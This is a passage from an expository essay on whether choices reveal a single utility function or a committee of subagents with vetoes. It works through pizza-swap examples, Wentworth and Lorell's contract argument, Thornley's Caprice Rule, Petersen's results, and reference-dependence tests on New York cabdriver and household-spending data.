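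One can try to work out how much memory a system's preferences require instead of choosing K. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) starts with preferences that may depend on the whole history. He treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and they remain equivalent if the same thing happens next in both. Under certain axioms, grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that still lets one evaluate plans step by step.

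An eater with a fixed penalty for changing toppings needs to remember only its current topping. An eater that wants to try everything also has to remember which other toppings it has tried, but not the order. With ten toppings, there are 512 possible sets of other toppings tried for each current one, or 5,120 combinations in all. Haskell's method would therefore show that the first eater has a much simpler utility function than the second.

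Haskell assumes that the agent can rank every combination of past and plan, so the argument can't show whether a system has a utility function. The agent would have to compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one, but nobody can offer a person that choice. Two histories also count as different if the agent would rather have lived through one than the other, even if they lead to identical choices from then on. An observer who sees only choices couldn't detect that difference.

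### Counting how often each option came up

Another way to limit memory is to ignore the order of events. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026), in *History-dependent Preferences*, study a person whose liking for an option depends on her past choices. Two of their axioms require that neither repeating a whole history several times nor reordering it changes how attractive an option is. They prove that a person satisfies both axioms if and only if the value of each option depends only on how frequently she chose each option in the past. With another axiom, an option's value depends only on how frequently she chose that option.

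With further axioms, including a taste for variety, they derive an exact formula. If φ(a | h) is the share of choices in history h that went to option a, the value of choosing a next is

v(a, h) = (1 − φ(a | h)) × u(a).

Suppose u is 3 for mushroom and 2 for anchovy, and an eater has had mushroom on three evenings out of four. Mushroom is now worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and anchovy is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the eater picks anchovy. If it picks the better topping every evening, its share of mushroom evenings will settle at about 60 percent, where the two values are equal.

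The formula predicts that when the menu has two toppings, their long-run shares will be in the same ratio as their utilities. If an eater offered only two toppings at a time chooses mushroom and anchovy in the ratio 3 to 2, and anchovy and pepperoni equally often, it should choose mushroom and pepperoni in the ratio 3 to 2. Any other ratio would refute the formula, provided the eater starts each pair with a fresh history.

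Unlike a one-step memory, a utility function that depends only on frequencies can't imitate David and John. Suppose someone gives them mushroom on Monday and anchovy on Tuesday, and on Wednesday they can keep anchovy or take mushroom plus a small bonus. They keep anchovy. If they had received the pizzas in the opposite order, they would keep mushroom and refuse anchovy plus the bonus. Each topping has a share of one half in both histories, so its value must be the same in both. The two refusals would then require each topping to be better than the other. This argument doesn't assume a taste for variety, so it also applies if familiarity makes an option more attractive, as in the habit models that economists fit to people's purchases.

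Dolgopolov and colleagues show that history stops mattering altogether if a person's choices depend on neither the order of past choices nor anything before the last K of them. Suppose K is 2 and the history is mushroom, anchovy. Repeating it gives two of each, and since order doesn't matter, we can put both anchovies last, so that the person remembers only anchovy. We could also put both mushrooms last, so that she remembers only mushroom. Each option must therefore be equally attractive after anchovy alone and after mushroom alone, and a similar argument works for any other histories.

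Puig (2022), in *Taste for Variety*, limits history differently. Each time a person consumes something, its utility falls by a constant factor. When she stops consuming it, its utility gradually recovers to its original level. For example, if the factor is one half, a dish worth 8 is worth 4 after she eats it once and 2 after she eats it twice in a row. Many earlier models tied how fast people recover to how fast they get tired of something, but Puig keeps the two separate, so a person might get tired of oysters quickly but recover slowly.

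Because recovery takes time, the order of meals matters in this model, but it matters in the wrong direction for David and John. Take an eater's last evening, so that it has no later meals to plan for. If it has just had mushroom and nothing else, mushroom is worth λu(mushroom), where λ is at most 1, and anchovy still has its full value. If it keeps mushroom when someone offers anchovy plus a bonus worth s, then λu(mushroom) ≥ u(anchovy) + s. If it has just had anchovy and makes the reverse refusal, then λu(anchovy) ≥ u(mushroom) + s. Adding these gives

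λ[u(mushroom) + u(anchovy)] ≥ u(mushroom) + u(anchovy) + 2s,

which is impossible if the toppings and the bonus have positive values. A defender of the unified model therefore can't simply say that David and John's choices depend on their recent past. She has to say what kind of dependence it is, and several natural kinds are wrong.

### Fixing the limit in advance

None of these limits makes the unified model refutable if a defender can change them after seeing the choices. If she says that an eater remembers only its last topping and an experiment shows that it remembers two, she can revise the limit to two, and then to three if another experiment refutes that. A utility function whose memory is as long as the record can fit any finite record. With five toppings, a memory of ten evenings distinguishes 9,765,625 histories, so she would almost never see the same one twice.

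The four dishes show the same problem on a smaller scale. The eater's choices refute a fixed cost for changing dishes, but the defender could reply that going from soup to pie or from salad to stew is unusually costly. That would fit all the choices so far. It wouldn't let us predict whether the eater will swap soup for a fifth dish, because the cost of that swap could be anything.

A fair test therefore requires the unified model's defender to write down the outcomes and the permitted kinds of history before anyone makes an offer. She should also say what the system does when it is indifferent, and whether a bonus is worth the same with every option. Philosophical arguments about which histories a person may reasonably care about could help her choose, but she must still choose in advance. The committee's defender must also specify the number of members and the veto rule in advance.

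If the choices have already happened, the two sides can settle on their limits using one part of the record and then test them on the rest. For example, someone could use an eater's first hundred swaps to estimate a penalty of 1.5 for changing toppings, then use that estimate to predict the next hundred. She can choose the model after seeing the first hundred swaps, as long as she can't adjust it to fit the next hundred.

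Another option is to allow any history but count complicated utility functions as worse explanations. In a discussion of this idea under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, one commenter argued that any system is an optimizer if we describe the world in a suitable language. Another replied that the choice of language matters less than it seems, because the lengths of descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them. He thought that any language in which absurd goals looked simple would be too complicated for a physical system to use.

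The first commenter answered that explanations can rank very differently in two languages even when the translator between them is fairly short. This is a serious problem for small experiments. A single scale with a penalty for change and a committee of two both have short descriptions, so if the only evidence is ten pairs of pizzas, the choice of language could easily determine which one looks simpler.

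## Predictions when the system can commit in advance

Two models that fit the same swaps may still make different predictions about whether the system would sign a binding agreement before any offers arrive. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee's members gain by agreeing beforehand to drop some of their vetoes, and that doing so completes the committee's preferences. Wentworth had held the opposite view since 2019 and credits Soares with changing his mind. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous. The pizza probabilities below are new.

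### Giving up a veto each

Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza. They know that one passer-by will offer anchovy for mushroom, and that a second will then offer pepperoni for anchovy. John vetoes the first swap, and David would veto the second, so they keep mushroom, which is worth 1 to David and 2 to John.

If David and John agree in advance not to block these swaps, they end up with pepperoni, which is worth 2 to David and 3 to John. The agreement has to be binding, because once they have anchovy, David would rather keep it. The agreement also gives the committee a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so a single utility function can now describe its choices.

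Whether John is willing to sign depends on how likely the second offer is. If its probability is r, signing gives him an expected utility of 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, which is more than 2 only if r is more than one half.

Wentworth and Lorell use a slightly different setup, in which each offer is a random topping in exchange for whatever the committee has. Suppose David and John start with cheese, and there are two kinds of evening:

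| Offers | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom, then anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Anchovy, then pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

If the two kinds are equally likely, David and John have an even chance of anchovy whether they sign or not. Signing just replaces an even chance of mushroom with an even chance of pepperoni, which raises David's expected utility from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

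### Why the agreement may need a lottery

If three quarters of evenings are of the second kind, the same agreement is bad for David because he would usually give up anchovy for pepperoni. His expected utility would drop from 2.5 to 2.25.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the agreement. John drops his veto for certain, but David drops his with probability one third, and they draw lots as soon as they sign. The chance of anchovy is still three quarters, as it was without the agreement, but the remaining quarter goes to pepperoni instead of mushroom, so each man gains 0.25.

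The general argument works the same way for any three options A, B and C where the system prefers B to A and doesn't rank C against either. Making the system more likely to swap A for C makes C more common, and making it more likely to swap C for B makes C less common. Some pair of swap probabilities therefore leaves C exactly as common as before, and the net effect is to replace A with B. As long as any such trio remains, the members can gain from another agreement. Unless their bargaining breaks down, they keep making agreements until a utility function can describe the system.

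The argument doesn't determine which agreement they will reach. When the two kinds of evening are equally likely, both men gain whenever David's probability of dropping his veto is more than half and less than twice John's. David prefers the low end of this range and John prefers the high end.

Most economists say that real markets have no representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if this is right, the traders are missing out on gains, and a third party could charge them for arranging the contracts.

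A single agent with incomplete preferences may have less reason to sign than a committee does. On either kind of evening, signing replaces one topping with another that the agent doesn't rank against it. So if the agent knew which kind of evening was coming, it would have no preference about signing. The principle of Statewise Maximality implies that it needn't prefer signing before it knows, either. Stochastic Dominance implies that it must, because signing makes the overall chances better. Francis and Gustafsson defend the second principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. A committee of expected utility maximizers doesn't have to settle this dispute, because signing raises each member's expected utility.

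### Beliefs, foresight and changing values

Wentworth and Lorell point out that the argument assumes the members agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David thinks only 20 percent of evenings will be of the first kind, and John thinks 80 percent will. Each expects to make most of the sacrifices. David will sign only if his probability of dropping his veto is less than half of John's, and John will sign only if David's probability is more than twice John's. No agreement of this form satisfies both. They could still bet on which kind of evening is coming, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the argument.

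The members also treat the future inconsistently, ignoring it when they respond to offers but caring about it when they sign. Wentworth and Lorell think this makes sense if something other than the members sets the system's preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution, or neural network training.

If the members do look ahead while trading, they will value a pizza partly for what they can trade it for. For example, if lots of vegetarians want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, David and John should be happy to trade pepperoni for mushroom. But mushroom becomes less valuable as less time remains to trade, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. The agreement would then have to specify how to respond to the time left and to new information, instead of giving a fixed ranking of toppings.

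### Looking ahead without signing

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems that people can shut down, thinks an agent can get these gains without completing its preferences. He had already argued that there are no coherence theorems of the kind people usually claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows which preferences a utility function can represent, but doesn't concern wasted resources. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete preferences. One critic replied that informal summaries of theorems often leave out assumptions, but agreed that completeness needs a separate argument.

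Thornley's Caprice Rule forbids a series of trades if another available series would lead to something at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent can choose arbitrarily among the rest.

In the case of the two passers-by, the agent can end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. Pepperoni is better than mushroom on both David's scale and John's, so the rule excludes mushroom but not anchovy or pepperoni. The agent therefore has to make the first swap and may make the second. Its preferences are still incomplete, since it could choose either mushroom or anchovy if nobody were going to offer pepperoni.

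This solution suits a single agent better than a committee. If the system takes anchovy and stops there, John is worse off than when he started. Even if it tosses a coin between anchovy and pepperoni, his expected utility is only 2, the same as with mushroom, so he still needs a promise about the second swap.

The Caprice Rule also creates a new kind of path dependence. An agent that has given up pepperoni for anchovy can't then swap anchovy for mushroom, because it would end up with a worse pizza than it started with. An agent that began with anchovy can make that swap, even though it holds the same pizza and receives the same offer.

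Thornley argues that the case for signing fails whether or not the agent looks ahead. An agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule. One that doesn't will never learn that it could have had pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted system, but the designer would need to know which opportunities are most likely.

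For example, suppose the system has to choose between mushroom and anchovy. Half the time, taking anchovy would lead to an offer of mushroom plus a bonus, and half the time, taking mushroom would lead to an offer of anchovy plus a bonus. If the system takes mushroom with probability p, the probability that it misses a better version of what it took is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for any p.

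### Offers nobody expected

Wentworth answered that the agent has to both look ahead and know which trades will become available. When someone offers David and John anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He suspected that Thornley's small examples work by giving most trades no chance of happening. He also noted that Thornley's agents never actively prefer to keep their preferences incomplete.

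Thornley replied that an uncertain agent can treat the first swap as a gamble. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it. On David's scale, the swap is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, compared with 1 for mushroom. On John's, it is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 2. The agent doesn't rank the gamble against mushroom, so the Caprice Rule allows either choice.

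Another commenter objected that the agent should still take the gamble, because it never leads to anything worse than mushroom and sometimes leads to something better. Thornley pointed out that this principle produces circular preferences. The agent would prefer anchovy to a gamble that gives a slightly smaller anchovy pizza on heads and mushroom plus a dollar on tails, and it would prefer that gamble to mushroom. By the same reasoning, it would prefer mushroom to a gamble between a slightly smaller mushroom pizza and anchovy plus a dollar, and it would prefer that gamble to anchovy.

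Sami Petersen gave the reply to Wentworth and Lorell a more formal basis in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule extends one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then eliminates anything it finds exactly as good as an eliminated option. For example, an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom and likes olives exactly as much as mushroom eliminates both mushroom and olives, even if it has never ranked olives against pepperoni. Bradley proves that at least one option always remains if and only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

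Petersen applies this test to whole plans, and breaks ties by excluding any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following his rule never settles for a plan when a strictly better one is available, even if the agent is uncertain about what will happen. The proofs don't limit the number of choices or options, so they partly answer the worry about larger worlds. But they assume that the agent can evaluate its plans given its beliefs, which could be hard in practice.

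Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. This can happen when an offer is a surprise. Suppose the agent turns down pepperoni for anchovy and is then unexpectedly offered mushroom. It doesn't rank mushroom against anchovy, but it has to refuse because it turned down pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. Petersen proves a limit on this effect when the options fall into separate groups, with every option ranked against everything in its own group and nothing outside it. However many choices the agent makes, its choice between the best options of different groups stays open. The limit doesn't apply to David and John's toppings, which can't be grouped this way because mushroom and anchovy both rank above cheese but not against each other.

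Wentworth objected that under the rule, as he understood it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the completion just happens all at once. Petersen replied that the agent could pick differently next time. Suppose it chooses anchovy from a menu of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. A complete ranking could explain this by making anchovy and pepperoni equally good, but it would then predict that the agent will choose anchovy plus a bonus over pepperoni. An agent with incomplete preferences might take the pepperoni. One long plan may fit a complete ranking, so an observer needs to see several separate problems to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

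### Who has a reason to sign

These arguments suggest a test of the committee model, although the test is an inference and Wentworth, Lorell and Thornley did not propose it. David and John have a reason to sign an agreement that removes their path dependence, but an eater who dislikes change would be worse off signing it.

The eater from the earlier example values mushroom at 0, anchovy at 1 and pepperoni at 2, and loses 1.5 whenever it changes toppings. If it signs an agreement to make both swaps, it gains 2 from the better topping but loses 3 from changing twice. It should decline unless it receives at least one unit of utility for signing, whereas David and John would each give up almost a unit to sign.

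The result doesn't depend on these numbers, or even on every change having the same cost. Let c₁ be the cost of going from mushroom to anchovy and c₂ the cost of going from anchovy to pepperoni. If the eater refuses each swap even with a bonus worth s, then

u(anchovy) − u(mushroom) + s ≤ c₁ and u(pepperoni) − u(anchovy) + s ≤ c₂.

Adding these inequalities gives u(pepperoni) − u(mushroom) + 2s ≤ c₁ + c₂, so signing up for both swaps leaves the eater at least 2s worse off. A separate cost for every pair of toppings can explain any refusal, but it can't explain why a system would sign up for two swaps that it refuses individually.

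A different unified model could explain it. Suppose the eater minds only whether its last pizza matches its first. Going from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy then costs 1.5 once, and the eater comes out ahead by 0.5. But it doesn't need a binding agreement, because it has no reason to stop at anchovy. The experimenter should therefore announce both offers in advance, and compare what happens with and without the chance to sign:

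| System | Cannot sign | Can sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David and John | Keep mushroom | Sign and get pepperoni |
| Eater that dislikes every change | Keeps mushroom | Declines and keeps mushroom |
| Eater that compares its last pizza with its first | Gets pepperoni | Gets pepperoni |
| Single agent following the Caprice Rule | Gets anchovy or pepperoni | Gets anchovy or pepperoni |

Only David and John get pepperoni when they can commit in advance but not when they can't. This pattern would still be imperfect evidence for subagents, because a person whose reference point moves with her holdings might do the same. She would like to go from mushroom to pepperoni, but knows that once she has anchovy she will hate to lose it, so she wants to bind her later self. Her conflict is between her own preferences at different times, not between two members with vetoes.

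The committee model also has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If David and John understand the offers, agree about their chances and can sign an agreement for free, they should sign. A defender of the model could explain a refusal by saying that they disagreed about the chances or couldn't agree on terms, and those explanations are sometimes true. But she has to say before the experiment how to check for them, or the model will fit both signing and refusing. Once the members have signed, their path dependence may disappear, so its absence in a system that has had time to make agreements is weak evidence against subagents.

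### Putting the signature into the history

A utility function over histories can fit either result of this test, just as it fit the refusals. The general construction makes the system's choice optimal whether it signs or declines.

A defender of the unified model could also say, more naturally, that the eater dislikes changing toppings on impulse but doesn't mind changes it has agreed to in advance. The penalty of 1.5 then applies only to changes it hasn't signed for, so it keeps mushroom when it can't sign and signs when it can, as David and John do. Wentworth's criterion for outcomes wouldn't exclude this, because the agreement is something people can offer the system.

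To prevent this, the defender has to decide before the test whether signed and unsigned swaps are different outcomes. If her list includes only the topping, any bonus and whether the topping changed, and each change carries a fixed penalty, the eater refutes her model by signing. If she lists the signature too, she can fit the first result, but her new model puts no penalty on signed changes, so it predicts that the eater will sign up for a single swap that improves its pizza. Suppose the eater is offered an agreement to swap mushroom for anchovy plus a small bonus and, on another evening, when it has anchovy, the reverse. Whatever values it gives the two toppings, it should sign at least one. David and John would sign neither, because one of them would lose each time.

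## Evidence from records of consumption and work

Economists ran into the problem of unrestricted histories when they tried to explain everyday behavior such as shopping and driving a taxi. They let a person's utility depend on her expectations or past purchases, and then had to ask whether any record of choices could contradict the resulting model. The records are of actual purchases and shifts, but nobody collected them to look for subagents.

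### Expectations as reference points

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) divides a person's utility into her ordinary enjoyment of what she gets and a feeling of gain or loss when she compares it with what she recently expected. Losses count for more than gains of the same size. For example, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, whatever she earned before.

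People who know what choices are coming can predict what they will choose. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore assume that a person expects only what she would choose, given that expectation. If v(y | x) is the utility of y to someone who expects x, she can expect x from a menu only if v(x | x) is at least as high as v(y | x) for every other option y. They call such an x a personal equilibrium. A menu can have several, since someone who expects mushroom may choose mushroom, but would have chosen anchovy if she had expected anchovy.

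Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, asked what the model implies for an observer who sees only choices without risk. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, restates their answer. Choices fit the model if and only if they come from a rule that compares every pair of options, allowing ties, and the rule needn't be transitive. The utilities can be built by making v(x | x) at least as high as v(y | x) whenever the rule ranks x at least as high as y, and lower otherwise. These requirements never conflict, because comparing x with y takes x as the reference point, while comparing y with x takes y. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula for gains and losses rules out nothing more, because an observer can choose the psychological dimensions of each option to fit.

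If an eater holding a pizza expects to keep it, this model allows 25 of the 27 patterns of swaps among three toppings, the same number as Guney and Richter's switching costs allow. It rules out only the two circular patterns, in which the eater would always choose a different pizza from the one it expected.

Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, agrees that without any rule for reference points the model fits all choices. It is enough to assume that a person's reference point is always whatever she chose, and that she gets a utility of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. This is the same construction as the one over histories, with the reference point in place of the rule of choice.

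But most applications of Kőszegi and Rabin's model use a stricter version, the preferred personal equilibrium. If a person could expect any of several options, she expects the one with the highest v(x | x). Freeman proves that choices fit this version if and only if they satisfy three conditions. One is that if she would choose an option from each of two menus, she would also choose it from the two combined. So someone who takes mushroom over anchovy, and mushroom over pepperoni, must be willing to take mushroom when all three are available.

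People sometimes violate this condition. In the attraction effect, a person switches to an option when someone adds an inferior version of it to the menu. A different model, by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2015), infers reference points from choices and can explain this effect.

The stricter version still allows some surprising behavior. Freeman's example is Larry, who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains. Gamble A gives him a 50% chance of $2,900 and a 50% chance of nothing. Gamble B gives him a 50% chance of nothing, a 25% chance of $2,000 and a 25% chance of $4,100. He can also take $1,000 for certain.

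| What Larry expects | Utility of $1,000 | Utility of A | Utility of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| A | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| B | −1,575 | −450 | −262.5 |

For example, A pays $1,450 on average. If Larry expects $1,000, he subtracts 1,500 from that for the even chance of falling $1,000 short and adds 950 for the even chance of getting $1,900 more, which leaves 900.

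Given a choice between $1,000 and A, he could expect to choose either and follow through, and he prefers to expect the $1,000. Between A and B, he could again follow through on either, and he prefers A. But between $1,000 and B, he can't expect to take the $1,000, because he would then switch to B. So he chooses $1,000 over A, A over B, and B over $1,000. If all three are available, he chooses A, although without B he would take the $1,000.

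Larry has one utility function, and his choices form a cycle. A committee that follows Masatlioglu and Ok's rule couldn't make these choices, because it always picks the option with the highest total when there is no status quo. Choices like Larry's would therefore be evidence for the unified model over the committee model.

The two models' predictions also differ when there is no risk and the choice is known in advance. Kőszegi and Rabin show that a person who knows exactly what she will be able to choose, with no risk involved, picks whatever she enjoys most, as in the standard theory. So a single eater of this kind who knows that an offer is coming should accept at least one of the two swaps between mushroom and anchovy for a small bonus. David and John refuse both, even if they know in advance.

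### Two conditions for a refutable model

Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that applying their theory takes judgment, for instance about which expectations count as recent. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, work out how much depends on such judgments when the data are prices and purchases. They don't assume a specific utility formula, so their results apply to reference dependence in general.

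An invented example shows what they prove. A shopper spends $12 a day on coffee and tea:

| Day | Price of coffee | Price of tea | She buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 5 teas |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 coffees, 2 teas |

On each day, the other day's drinks would have cost only $9. If she always prefers more to less, Monday's choice implies that she likes Monday's drinks better and Tuesday's implies the opposite, so no utility function over drinks fits both choices. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing A when B is affordable and B when A is affordable.

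Suppose that her utility depends on a reference point that we don't know. We can say that on each day she expected exactly what she bought, that each cup above her expectation adds 1 to her utility, and that each cup below it subtracts 3. On Monday, giving up one tea would pay for two coffees, so she would lose 3 and gain 2. Giving up two coffees for another tea would be even worse. The same holds on Tuesday with the drinks reversed, so both purchases are the best she could make.

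Blow and Crawford's first proposition is that every record of purchases fits some reference-dependent utility function, unless the data let a researcher predict the reference points precisely. In their proof, a unit gained is worth no more than the good's lowest price in the record, and a unit lost is worth at least its highest price. The utility function is continuous and the person always prefers more of each good, so requiring these properties would not rule out any record.

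Blow and Crawford's second proposition covers a shopper whose reference points are known, perhaps from a diary. If her preferences can change in any way when her reference point changes, we can give her a separate utility function for each reference point. Suppose she expected one coffee on Monday and one and a half on Tuesday. We can then fit one function to Monday's choices and another to Tuesday's. Her choices can contradict the model only if they conflict on days with exactly the same reference point. Blow and Crawford point out that the fitted preferences may have to jump between reference points that are very close together, and they haven't worked out which choices the model would rule out if it banned such jumps.

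Adding the assumption of constant sensitivity makes the model refutable. The shopper then has one ranking of drinks for when she gets more coffee than she expected and another for when she gets less, but how much more or less doesn't affect the ranking. If she had expectations about both coffee and tea, she would have four rankings.

If only coffee has a reference point, the choices of the shopper who expected one coffee on Monday and one and a half on Tuesday now contradict the model. She got more than she expected on both days, and no single ranking fits both choices. But if she expected one coffee on Monday and six on Tuesday, she got more than she expected on Monday and less on Tuesday. Her choices then fit a utility function in which a coffee is worth half a tea above the reference point and two teas below it.

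If reference points are predictable and sensitivity is constant, a person's choices can refute the model in two ways. They might be inconsistent within one of the rankings, or she might choose one bundle when she should have preferred another affordable one on the other side of a reference point. Blow and Crawford show that loss aversion rules out the second problem.

A model with variable sensitivity can still be refuted as long as researchers fix its formula and cannot choose a new exponent for each reference point. Masatlioglu and Ok, for instance, fix the exponent at 0.8 in their example of loss aversion.

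### New York cabdrivers

Many cabdrivers choose their own hours, which makes them useful for studying how people respond to changes in pay. In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour. This is surprising, because a driver could earn the same money in less time by working more on good days and less on bad ones. Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers aim for a certain amount each day and are much less interested in working once they reach it.

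The economist Henry Farber later collected new records and estimated the drivers' targets from their behavior. A model with targets fitted better than one without, but his estimates of the targets were unstable, and he doubted that the model was useful. Blow and Crawford's first proposition suggests why. If a researcher infers reference points from the same choices they are supposed to explain, the results may depend mostly on the assumed formulas.

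Blow and Crawford reanalyze Farber's data using targets they can calculate. The data cover 21 drivers, 584 shifts and 13,461 trips between June 1999 and May 2001. One kind of target is the driver's average over his other shifts, and another is what he did on his previous shift. The targets apply to hours, earnings or both, and some also adjust for weather or time of day.

The test depends on the definition of a driver's hourly pay. If it includes time spent waiting for passengers, every day's options start from the same point, no work and no earnings, and differ only in how fast earnings rise. A driver on a better-paid day could then have chosen anything available on a worse-paid day, but not the reverse, so his choices couldn't violate the weak axiom. Blow and Crawford instead treat waiting, which takes up about 25 to 40 percent of a shift, as a fixed amount of time lost in a day's work.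 Each of two days can then offer options that the other doesn't, which makes a violation possible.

With this definition, 14 of the 21 drivers violate the weak axiom. The seven who satisfy it have between 6 and 19 shifts each, so some may have satisfied it by chance. Most of the violations are small. Economists measure them by how much a person's budgets would have to shrink for the inconsistency to disappear, and even the least consistent driver's budgets would have to shrink by only 1.6 percent.

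Blow and Crawford say that reference-dependent models can fit almost all of most drivers' choices, but their tables report results by driver and don't count choices. The standard model fits seven drivers exactly. A model with average hours and earnings as targets fits nine, and one with the previous shift's hours and earnings as targets also fits nine, though not the same nine. A researcher who chose the best target for each driver after seeing the results, including targets for hours alone or earnings alone, could claim twelve exact fits.

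#### A penalty for fitting anything

More flexible models fit more data, so Blow and Crawford use a score based on work by the economist Reinhard Selten. In its simplest form, the score is the share of a person's choices that the model fits, minus the probability that it would fit random choices. A model that fits all choices, including random ones, scores 0, the same as a model that fits none.

This score can also compare explanations of the pizza committee's swaps. Suppose all 59,049 patterns of swaps among five toppings are equally likely in random data.

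| Model | Pairs it fits | Random patterns it fits | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One utility function over toppings | 9 of 10 | 0.9% | 0.89 |
| Committee with vetoes | 10 of 10 | 7.2% | 0.93 |
| One scale with a fixed cost for changing | 10 of 10 | 4.0% | 0.96 |
| One utility function over any histories | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |

The committee scores higher than a single utility function over toppings, but lower than a single eater who dislikes change. The differences among the top three are small, and ten pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion. The perfect fit of the utility function over histories doesn't count in its favor.

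Few drivers with long records fit any model exactly, so Blow and Crawford replace the share of choices with a measure of closeness. It equals 1 for an exact fit and falls as the driver's choices get farther from the nearest set of choices that would fit the model exactly.

Driver 11 worked only six shifts, and both the standard model and the reference-dependent model, which uses average hours and earnings as targets, fit his record exactly. Random choices would satisfy the standard model about 58 percent of the time and the reference-dependent model about 70 percent of the time, so the standard model scores higher, at 0.42 against 0.30. Driver 17 worked ten shifts. The standard model's closeness for him is 0.21 and its score is −0.01, slightly worse than a model with no predictive power. The reference-dependent model fits his record exactly and scores 0.68, even though about a third of random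 records would also fit.

#### Which drivers have targets?

With average hours and earnings as targets, the reference-dependent model scores higher than the standard model for six drivers, lower for eight, and the same for the other seven.

Neither total is as informative as it looks. Seven of the eight drivers for whom the standard model wins are the ones it fits exactly. It was bound to win for those seven, because a more flexible model can't improve on a perfect fit and is penalized more. The seven ties are the drivers with the longest records, at least 39 shifts each. Blow and Crawford generated up to 20,000 random records for each of these drivers without finding any that fit, so they couldn't measure closeness and set it to zero for both models. These drivers worked 358 of the 584 shifts, so about three fifths of the data don't help show which model is better.

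If we leave out those seven drivers and the six with ten or fewer shifts, eight remain. The reference-dependent model does better for five of them and worse for three. The standard model fits two of those three exactly.

Averaged over all 21 drivers, the model with both targets scores 0.029 higher than the standard model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). The model with only an hours target does slightly better, with an average gain of 0.051, but almost all of this comes from driver 1, whose score rises from 0 to 1. Without him, the average gain is about 0.003. The model with only an earnings target does slightly worse than the standard model, although most earlier researchers were interested in earnings targets.

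The result also depends on the choice of reference point. If the target is the hours a driver worked on his previous shift, the reference-dependent model scores 0.064 lower than the standard one on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). In their January 2026 draft, Blow and Crawford said that reference dependence did better for many drivers. In their July revision, they conclude that neither model is clearly better overall, but that it would be a mistake to rule out reference dependence in advance. These data don't show that drivers in general have targets, though some may well have them.

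A clearer result is that both models score higher without an assumption that earlier studies of reference dependence shared, that hours and earnings contribute separately to utility. Under this assumption, how much a driver values another dollar doesn't depend on how long he has worked. If either model failed in an earlier study, the assumption might have been the cause.

### Habits in household spending

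Reference points can also come from past consumption. In *Habits Revealed* (2010), Ian Crawford (not the Crawford of the cabdriver study) tests a model in which a household's utility in each period depends on its current consumption and its past consumption of certain habit-forming goods.

A smoker who has no habits in this sense shows what such a test looks for. Cigarettes cost $5 a pack in spring and $6 in summer, and she buys 10 packs in spring and 12 in summer, for $122. Buying 12 in spring and 10 in summer would have cost $120. If she foresaw the prices, bought the same amounts of everything else, and doesn't care whether pleasure comes sooner or later, she could have had the same total enjoyment for $2 less, so her purchases don't fit the model.

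This argument fails if smoking is habit-forming. Her enjoyment of 12 packs in summer may depend on having smoked 10 in spring, and reversing the seasons would change what she had smoked before each one. Her purchases might therefore have been the best available.

Crawford makes the habit model testable by splitting the price of each habit-forming good into what consuming it is worth to the household now and its effect on utility in the next period. If a $5 pack of cigarettes gives the smoker $7 worth of enjoyment but makes the next period $2 worse, the parts are $7 and −$2. Researchers see only the $5, so they have to search for a discount rate and a way of splitting every price that fit the household's purchases. Each period's bundle includes the previous period's habit-forming goods, and the test is whether the household could have saved money by rearranging these bundles across periods.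 If some discount rate and split leave no such saving, a habit-based utility function fits the purchases exactly. If none do, either the model with one period of memory is false for that household or the data contain errors.

The model's memory can be longer, but it must be shorter than the record, as with the eater who remembers the last K toppings. Crawford also cites Felix Kubler's proof that this kind of data can't be used to test completely general models, in which consumption at different times can interact in any way.

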